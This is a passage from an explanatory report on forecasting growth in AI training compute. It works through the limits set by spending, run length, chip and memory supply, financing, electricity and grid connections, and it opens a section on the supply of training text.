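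Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these trends give 3.5-fold yearly growth, but training compute for frontier language models grew fivefold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 could come from using a larger share of the chips, joining several sites or doing less precise arithmetic. This remainder is rough because the growth rates come from different samples of computers and models.

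| Factor | Recent growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest system | About 2.35-fold | Investors' willingness to pay |
| Price-performance | 1.4- to 1.5-fold | The pace of chip improvement |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold | About nine months |
| Share of the developer's chips | Unknown | 100% |
| Utilisation | Small | 100% |

Developers can increase training compute by running training for longer, using a larger share of their chips for one run, or raising utilisation, but the gain from each is limited. A developer that goes from using 20% of its chips for one run to using 80% gains a factor of four and cannot repeat that gain. While such gains last, training compute grows faster than the stock of chips, so extrapolating the past trend overstates later growth.

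Developers probably still have room to raise the share of their compute that they use for training. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs. But serving customers requires the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models for users was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold. The demand estimate is very uncertain, but a developer that is already turning away paying customers will lose revenue if it moves chips to training.

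### The limit on run length

The nine-month limit on useful run length comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a developer wants a finished model by a certain date, that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and that the developer has to fix both at the start. A run of L years must begin L years before the deadline, so its effective compute is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

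The first term rises with the length of the run, L, and the second falls because the chips and methods are older. The product is largest when L = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14 months. If the trend among 38 frontier models continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

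The limit on run length depends on how fast methods improve. The same formula gives less than five months with the tenfold yearly improvement that Ho considers most likely, and a year with a twofold improvement. Slower software progress would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would partly offset the slowdown.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, fivefold growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer runs, although growth rates since 2020 imply closer to a fifth. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, in larger clusters or across several sites.

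### What happens when budgets stop growing

Spending has a less definite limit than the length of training runs, but it matters more. Nesov compared, at two-year intervals, the systems used to train frontier models and projected their cost forward.

| Year | Training system | Top speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
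| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770 billion |

Speed grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. From 2024 to 2026, cost grew 2.35-fold a year and price-performance 1.42-fold. Nesov considered a $140 billion system barely plausible, and a $770 billion system out of reach unless AI had by then become far more capable. Once budgets stop growing, only price-performance is left, and it improves about 1.4-fold a year. The number of years needed for a 2,000-fold increase is

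ln 2,000 / ln 3.55 = 6.0 at the old rate

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 at the new rate

The increase that took from 2022 to 2028 would therefore take until about 2050 to repeat.

The near-term part of this projection has held up well. Forecasters often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Nesov's figure for Abilene amounts to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and in June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.0 million that November. The later part is untested because budgets are still rising.

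A reader objected to the long slow period and proposed counting chips instead of dollars. Training compute then depends on computing power per square millimetre of chip, the total chip area produced, and the share used in one training run. The reader expected these to grow 1.35-, 1.65- and 1.5-fold a year in the near term, which together give roughly Nesov's rate. Later the share would stop rising, but production would still grow about 1.3-fold and performance per square millimetre 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold a year. If customers' budgets stopped growing, chip designers such as Nvidia would also have to accept lower profit margins, so the same money would buy more chips.

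Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would multiply compute per dollar by 2.5, equal to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year, but this could happen only once. Nesov also thought that more chip production would not help much if cost limits the size of a single system, because chips are becoming more complicated to make and their cost per unit of area is unlikely to fall.

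At 1.56-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.6. The doubling time would rise from under 7 months to about 19 months on the reader's figures and 25 months on Nesov's. Both the reader and Nesov expect a large slowdown if budgets level off, but their calculations can't be used to predict when that will happen.

### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow before investors reached their spending limit, because investors wait for results between expansions and the waits get longer. They estimated the lead time at each level of investment.

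| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

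Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds of chips a few days ahead, but Meta had to wait six months for an extra 10,000. Upgrading a chip factory requires equipment that comes largely from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, and permits can add more time.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 67-fold to $1 trillion in ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years, around the end of 2030. They moved the date to about 2035 to allow for longer lead times.

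The size of that delay depends on how often investors stop to wait. In Edelman and Ho's main estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps, so lead times would grow by 1.8 years. If the longer lead time delayed only the last delivery, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2032.

The cluster slips to 2035 only if the delays accumulate. Suppose investors approve each 2.2-fold expansion separately and wait the full added lead time before each approval. The extra wait rises from zero to 1.8 years and averages 0.9 years, so 5.3 expansions add 4.9 years and move the date to 2035. But Edelman and Ho also describe investors expanding in tenfold steps. That would take only 1.8 expansions and add about 1.7 years, so the cluster would again arrive in 2032.

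Their post is also inconsistent about how quickly lead times grow. The main argument uses "around a year" per tenfold increase in investment, but a passage near the end uses eight months and allows that the true figure might be four. If delays accumulate over every 2.2-fold expansion, eight months per tenfold increase gives a date of 2034 and four months gives 2032. In the table, lead times rise by four to five years as investment grows ten-thousandfold, which is closer to a year per tenfold increase than to eight months.

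Some projects have been much faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay for a large expansion at once. Investors might stop waiting for sales figures if tests of new models became good enough to predict revenue. Edelman and Ho expected these factors to reduce the slowdown but not prevent it.

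They also expected that the slowdown would not show up in the size of training runs for one or two years. If a developer's stock of compute grows 2.2-fold a year and its largest run grows fivefold a year, the share of compute going to that run must grow 2.3-fold a year. A developer that starts by using a fifth of its compute on its largest run would be using all of it after about two years.

### Growth in late 2026

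The slowdown in developers' spending has not yet appeared. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho assumed. Computing power grows faster than spending because chips improve. The power drawn by OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power quadrupled in each of those years.

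The world's chip supply is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown within that period, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The total stock of chips grew faster from 2022, by about 3.3-fold a year, because the sales boom of 2023 added to a small base. By late 2026, its annual growth had fallen to 2.6-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

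A few developers can outgrow the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, were:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
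| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were then operating worldwide, assuming chips enter service three months after sale. By that estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the total, and all five developers used about 38%. Cloud customers, smaller AI companies and systems that recommend posts and advertisements used much of the rest.

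If a group starts with a share s and its compute grows by a factor a each year while the world's grows by a factor w, the time until its share reaches a ceiling m is

years = ln(m/s) / ln(a/w)

A similar calculation by You shows that two companies with a combined 20% of the world's compute would have about 80% within five years if their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold. At the slower world growth of late 2026, they would reach that share sooner. The table uses 80% as the ceiling and starts from the end of 2025.

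| Who grows fourfold a year | If world supply grows threefold | If world supply grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Early 2031 | Early 2029 |
| All five developers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |

If chips take six months to enter service instead of three, all these dates come 7 to 12 months earlier. The dates for all five may be too early, since Google and Meta do not publish enough to show whether their AI laboratories are growing fourfold. After reaching the ceiling, a developer can grow faster than the world's chip supply only by taking chips from a rival. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of Colossus 2.

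You calculates that fourfold growth after that point would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The largest sites have also grown faster than the chip supply. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026.

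Long construction times make the next part of this trend partly predictable. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which would be a doubling every ten months. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 6.5 million by then. Builders could still speed up or expand known sites, but a completely new site of that size would have to be built in a time closer to Colossus 1's than to the two or three years in Edelman and Ho's table. Hyperion is now expected earlier than they predicted, which was late 2029 or 2030.

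### Memory and packaging

The processor accounts for less than half the cost of an AI chip's components. It sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data, and advanced packaging joins the two with very short connections. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity can limit how many finished chips the industry makes.

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. Epoch AI concluded that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip output that year. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, the packaging shortage was worst in late 2024 and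 early 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. The increase fits the evidence that AI companies were already buying nearly all the memory available, but it does not prove a shortage, since newer chips may simply contain more memory.

AI used only about an eighth of advanced processor production in 2025, so the industry could make another one-time gain, of about eightfold, by displacing phones, computers and other products. If AI's demand for that capacity grew 1.65-fold a year, as Nesov's critic assumed for chip production, AI would need all of the 2025 capacity after about four years. Further growth would then depend on new factories, which companies would have to start building years earlier.

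Supply can still jump when a better chip arrives. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also faster. A forecast based on one quarter would therefore be unreliable.

### Paying for the expansion

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have paid for much of their construction with cash generated by their businesses. From 2023 to early 2026, however, their combined capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, on those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from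 about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

A company that passes that point can keep building by using savings, borrowing or selling shares, and all five remain profitable. But further growth then depends on how much lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

In August 2026, lenders seemed willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic had announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion had no such protection and would be repaid after the others. They charged 8.5%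 interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion of debt paid for data centres, with partial support from Google.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Revenue supported that view. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of 2026. But most of the debt in the Anthropic case depended on guarantees from two rich suppliers, which can guarantee only a limited amount of other companies' debt.

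Three months later SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, became much less optimistic. Its *How to Price a GPU Loan*, from mid-2026, had forecast yearly capital spending on AI of well above $2 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion of outstanding debt by 2029. On 13 November the firm cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. The earlier figures for 2027 and 2029 in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

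| Year | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | About $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | −40% |

SemiAnalysis gave two main reasons for cutting its forecast, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The leading developers added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and lenders and investors became more cautious, especially about projects without a large technology company behind them. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres were a smaller factor.

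The cut in dollars is much larger than the cut in compute. 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, attributed most of the dollar cut to lower memory prices, followed by lower profit margins at Nvidia. The Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reported that the forecast for chip shipments from 2026 to 2030 fell by only 17%. If chip supply is growing 2.5-fold a year, a 17% cut amounts to a delay of two to three months. Nesov's critic also expected margins to fall once budgets came under pressure.

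The growth rates in the two forecasts matter more than the cut. Under the revised forecast, spending grows about 14% a year from 2027 to 2030. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power of new chips would grow about 1.7-fold a year, down from 2.5-fold in late 2026. The earlier forecast also implied a slowdown, to about 1.9-fold. Faster price cuts would raise both growth rates for a time.

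Financial analysts expect spending to flatten even sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' capital spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

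If spending stopped growing, growth in the world's chip stock would slow gradually, because the chips already bought stay in use. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of it. If spending then stays constant and price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the next year's purchases equal 89% of the existing stock (0.6 × 1.49). The stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring retired chips. Nesov's abrupt drop applies to the size of a new training system bought with a fixed budget.

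Chips may also stop being the scarce input. Eastmoney (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis saw AI chip prices starting to fall in late November. SemiAnalysis warned that new American export restrictions could create a surplus by leaving more chips in the United States just as Google and Amazon increase supplies of their own. Developers could then get chips more easily, but they would still need money to buy them and data centres with enough electricity to run them.

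## Projecting the electricity supply

Every AI chip draws a known amount of power, so forecasters can convert a forecast of compute into a forecast of electricity demand. They then ask whether developers can get that much electricity in time.

### From chips to gigawatts

The power a data centre needs is

power = number of chips × watts per chip × server overhead × site overhead

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, gives typical values for the power that AI chips and their data centers draw. Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts. Networking, cooling and other equipment in the servers roughly double that, and the rest of the site adds another 10% to 30%. Using the 10% figure, the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 needed 100,000 × 700 watts × 2 × 1.1 = 154 megawatts, close to the site's peak capacity of around 150 megawatts.

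Nvidia's newer B200 chip draws 1,000 watts and does the work of 2.27 H100s, so about 485,000 B200s would provide the 1.1 million H100-equivalents expected at Colossus 2. Including their servers, they would need 970 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the site's IT power, which excludes cooling, at 946 megawatts. The close match is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI calculates some sites' power from their chip counts. To get total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, which gives 1.3 gigawatts for Colossus 2.

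To project this forward, a forecaster has to allow for better chips and longer runs. Newer chips do more work per watt, and a longer run needs fewer chips at once. EPRI therefore uses the formula

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Suppose a developer could use all of Colossus 2 for 100 days in late 2026, at 40% utilisation. The run would use 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Three years later, the developer starts a larger run that finishes in 2030. If energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, as it has for leading AI chips, and runs become 15% longer each year, the new run lasts 152 days and needs 4.2 times less power for the same compute. Its total power demand then depends on how fast training compute grows.

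| Yearly growth in training compute | Size of the 2030 run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, like world chip sales | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 gigawatts |
| 3.3-fold, like the computing power of the largest site | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 11 gigawatts |
| 4.2-fold, like frontier training compute since 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 24 gigawatts |

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a figure of 30 gigawatts for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. At the fastest rate, a single run would need about four-fifths of that.

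### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI used the same formula in August 2025, starting from the roughly 100 megawatts that the largest training runs drew early that year. They assumed the following growth rates.

| Factor | Assumed growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Energy efficiency | 1.33- to 1.52-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.1- to 1.2-fold |

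The higher efficiency figure allows for a move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which could double the work done per watt. The projection uses many random combinations of values from these ranges. The power needed for the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year in the main estimate, and between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold in the middle 80% of results. At these rates, the largest run would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

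Their main estimate implies that a training run in late 2026 would draw a little under 0.6 gigawatts, less than half of Colossus 2's total power. The worked example gives higher figures for the same compute growth because it assumes one run uses the whole site.

Power for training has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI expects faster growth because developers can't keep lengthening their runs and would need more chips at once to keep compute growing at its past rate. But a developer that can't train for longer might accept a smaller run. EPRI acknowledges this and includes an alternative projection in which the 2.2-fold trend continues. The paper doesn't model the supply of electricity or establish whether anyone could obtain 10 gigawatts for a single run by 2030.

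In November 2026, the largest site by IT power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was second, and OpenAI's Abilene site was third at 824 megawatts. The forecast implies a training run that draws 3 to 12 times the total power of Colossus 2.

Since mid-2024, the power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Current plans fall short of that trend. The largest site in the November ranking's projections, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, which would be a doubling in about 16 months. But the ranking includes only projects under construction, and the fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so a site started in 2027 could still restore the trend.

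### Why power takes years to expand

Large data centres usually need a connection to the public grid. The grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the extra load, and the local utility may have to install transformers, build transmission lines or find new sources of power.

| What the project needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a new American power plant | About 5 years |
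| Grid connection for an American site above 200 megawatts | More than 4.5 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A large gas plant, from order to operation | 3 to 4 years |
| A small gas plant, from order to operation | 1.5 to 2 years |

The figure for power plants is a Goldman Sachs estimate of the median time from application to operation, reported in *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (Mills, 2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the figure for large sites. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives the times for transformers and turbines. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives the times for complete gas plants.

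The IEA's estimate of five years to get a turbine is longer than Epoch AI's estimate for a whole plant, perhaps because manufacturers' order books filled up between the two. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Manufacturers are expanding cautiously. Siemens plans to raise its yearly output from 17 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 30 by 2028, but the IEA expects few new factories across the industry.

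Transmission lines can require agreements with hundreds of landowners, and one American project needed 1,700. The highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt site that relied on the grid would need several.

The length of the connection queue is a poor measure of the shortage, though forecasters often cite it. Goldman Sachs counts about 2,600 gigawatts of power plants and storage waiting to connect in the United States, more than twice the country's installed capacity. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports just over 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, including data centres, so the two counts must use different definitions of a waiting project. Developers will also never build many of the queued projects.

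### The case that power will run short first

Goldman Sachs argued in October 2026 that power was the biggest risk to the trillions of dollars that companies plan to spend on AI. Jason Tofsky, who leads the bank's digital infrastructure investment banking, called it "probably the forever bottleneck". The bank expects data centres' power demand worldwide to rise 170% between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60% of the growth in the United States. Companies are borrowing to buy hardware before they have secured electricity for it, so grid delays would also delay their revenue.

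That May, Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026) had similarly argued in *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* that AI agents running around the clock would expose shortages of power, grid equipment and cooling. Fortune's report on their paper (2026) also quoted Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who expects large shortages and sees a lack of workers as the underlying problem.

Goldman Sachs sells investments in this kind of infrastructure, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its figures also suggest that many of the delays had a different cause. Mills reports that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects since January. Of these, 76 had faced local opposition, so faster turbine deliveries would not have helped most of them. A speaker on a Latitude Media podcast accepted that power was already limiting data centres but warned that it could become "a comfortable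 scapegoat" for AI companies with other problems.

The IEA has no such investments to sell, and it also expects physical limits to slow construction. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, explains that shortages of energy equipment and chips have kept the agency's forecast for 2030 close to its 2025 forecast, despite the surge in spending. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of 1.25-fold a year. If chips keep becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.75-fold a year. That is well below the 2.6-fold growth of late 2026 and close to the rate that SemiAnalysis's revised spending forecast implies for new chips. The IEA's projection also reflects its view of demand, so electricity accounts for only part of the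 expected slowdown.

### Ways around the grid

Epoch AI responded to such arguments in December 2025, saying that power shortages would add months to construction times, but not years. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay would leave developers with about 37% less compute on any given date than they would otherwise have. But the growth rate would fall only while the delays were getting longer.

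The argument rests mainly on cost. In frontier data centres, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost by less than a fifth. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips, and a gas plant to run it at $3.5 billion. Chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, so $20 billion of chips left idle for a year while waiting for power could lose about a third of their value, or $6.6 billion, which is more than the plant costs.

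When a turbine factory is sold out, a buyer can pay to take another customer's place in the queue but cannot pay to make the factory produce faster. Epoch AI calculated that GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, would together build more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. American customers provide 20% to 40% of these companies' revenue, and grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand. If American customers buy the same share of the turbines, the United States would gain 32 to 64 gigawatts of reliable capacity for all uses. Epoch AI assumed that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by then, so AI companies would have to outbid many other buyers or find other sources of power.

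**On-site generation.** A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building its own power plant, as xAI did with gas turbines at Colossus 1. The largest campuses proposed in 2025 would supply all their own power, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centres, but most are still only plans. *The IEA Weighs in* gives a total of 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site capacity. Builders had started on only 5.6 gigawatts of that, enough to run about four sites the size of Colossus 2.

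The IEA doubts that on-site power will work well on a large scale. An AI data centre's power use swings quickly, and a gas plant may struggle to follow it without batteries. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case one fails. Gas has to reach the site too, and in New Mexico state regulators blocked a pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project was delayed or cancelled.

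Solar panels need no pipeline and are easier to buy. The United States could install 200 gigawatts of them in five years, which Epoch AI estimates would provide about 40 gigawatts of steady supply. But two gigawatts of panels cover an area the size of Manhattan, and Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre that would run mainly on solar power.

**Flexible demand.** Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, such as hot afternoons when many people use air conditioning. Much of it is idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the American grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of data centres if those data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. A 1% cut would raise this to 126 gigawatts.

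Google has agreed to reduce demand in this way in Indiana and Tennessee. But Epoch AI thinks the national estimates may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried the method at close to this scale. Technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed that it could require new data centres to cut their power use in emergencies. Ostrovsky (2026) remarks in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

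A developer that can't get 10 gigawatts at one site could split the training across several. At each training step, every site processes part of the text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine their results, and all make the same update. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of this kind, with data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

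The exchange has to be quick compared with the calculation. In the example, the model has 72 trillion parameters, and each step takes about 5 seconds. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. With 16 bits per parameter and a connection of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, the exchange takes

0.024 + (72 × 10¹² × 16) / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

This lengthens training by less than 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the data centres, even excluding the chips.

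The weakest assumption is the batch size, the amount of text per step. To make each step last 5 seconds, Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times as large as those used for DeepSeek-V3. It extrapolated this batch size from much smaller experiments. With smaller batches, the sites would have to exchange results more often.

Some companies already train this way over shorter distances. Google has trained Gemini models in several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes large companies connecting gigawatt-scale sites, which would let them split a 10-gigawatt run into ten blocks. Splitting a run removes the need for one enormous grid connection but leaves total electricity use about the same.

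**Building abroad.** Developers can also look for countries with more available power. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates that could grow to five, and IFP reports that the data centre company Scala proposed a five-gigawatt campus in Brazil. So far, though, North America has 80% of the power capacity in the giant projects that Uptime Intelligence identified in 2025. Foreign sites also carry risks. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, and Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

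### Signs of a power shortage in 2026

The most direct evidence that power had become the binding input would be many finished chips sitting unused for lack of electricity. Developers would start to cancel or postpone chip orders, and sites with a working power supply would become much more expensive.

By a rough calculation, builders had to add about 26 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 to run all the new chips. Dividing the 2.6-fold yearly growth in the world's AI compute by a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency gives 1.86-fold growth in power, enough to raise the 30 gigawatts of late 2025 to about 56 a year later. If builders added much less than 26 gigawatts, many chips must have been idle. Outsiders can't yet reliably compare the capacity added with the capacity needed, because Epoch AI's database of sites covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

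Construction records give mixed evidence. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during the year. By early November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly done so if their cooling is included. Abilene had grown from 0.3 gigawatts in April to about one gigawatt, close to the 1.2 gigawatts planned for 2026. This suggests that the best-funded projects could still get power roughly on time.

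Other projects were in more trouble. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) describes late permits and shortages of workers and turbines, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of the planned capacity may be built in the near term. First-time developers account for almost half of the American projects. The article also cites a warning by the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centres can hold. Chipmakers had not yet warned of this problem, possibly because they could not tell how many chips were idle.

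People in the industry have also changed their minds about what limits them. Before the building boom of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Longport reported that by about March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the main limit had moved from power and data centres back to chip manufacturing.

The fall in chip prices that SemiAnalysis reported in late November could mean that the limit has moved again, this time to power, since buyers without powered sites have less use for new chips. Cautious lenders could also cause prices to fall. The cost of renting chips already running would help distinguish a power shortage from a fall in demand for AI. A shortage would keep rents high because few new chips could enter service, while a fall in demand would lower rents along with chip prices.

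## Projecting the supply of training data

More chips and electricity let a developer train a larger model, but a larger model also needs more text, according to the Chinchilla formula. The supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than data centre capacity. To predict when text will run short, forecasters estimate how much text developers could use and compare it with how much future training runs will need.

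### How much text exists

The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper that they revised heavily in 2024. They start from the web pages that search engines index:

stock in tokens = number of pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

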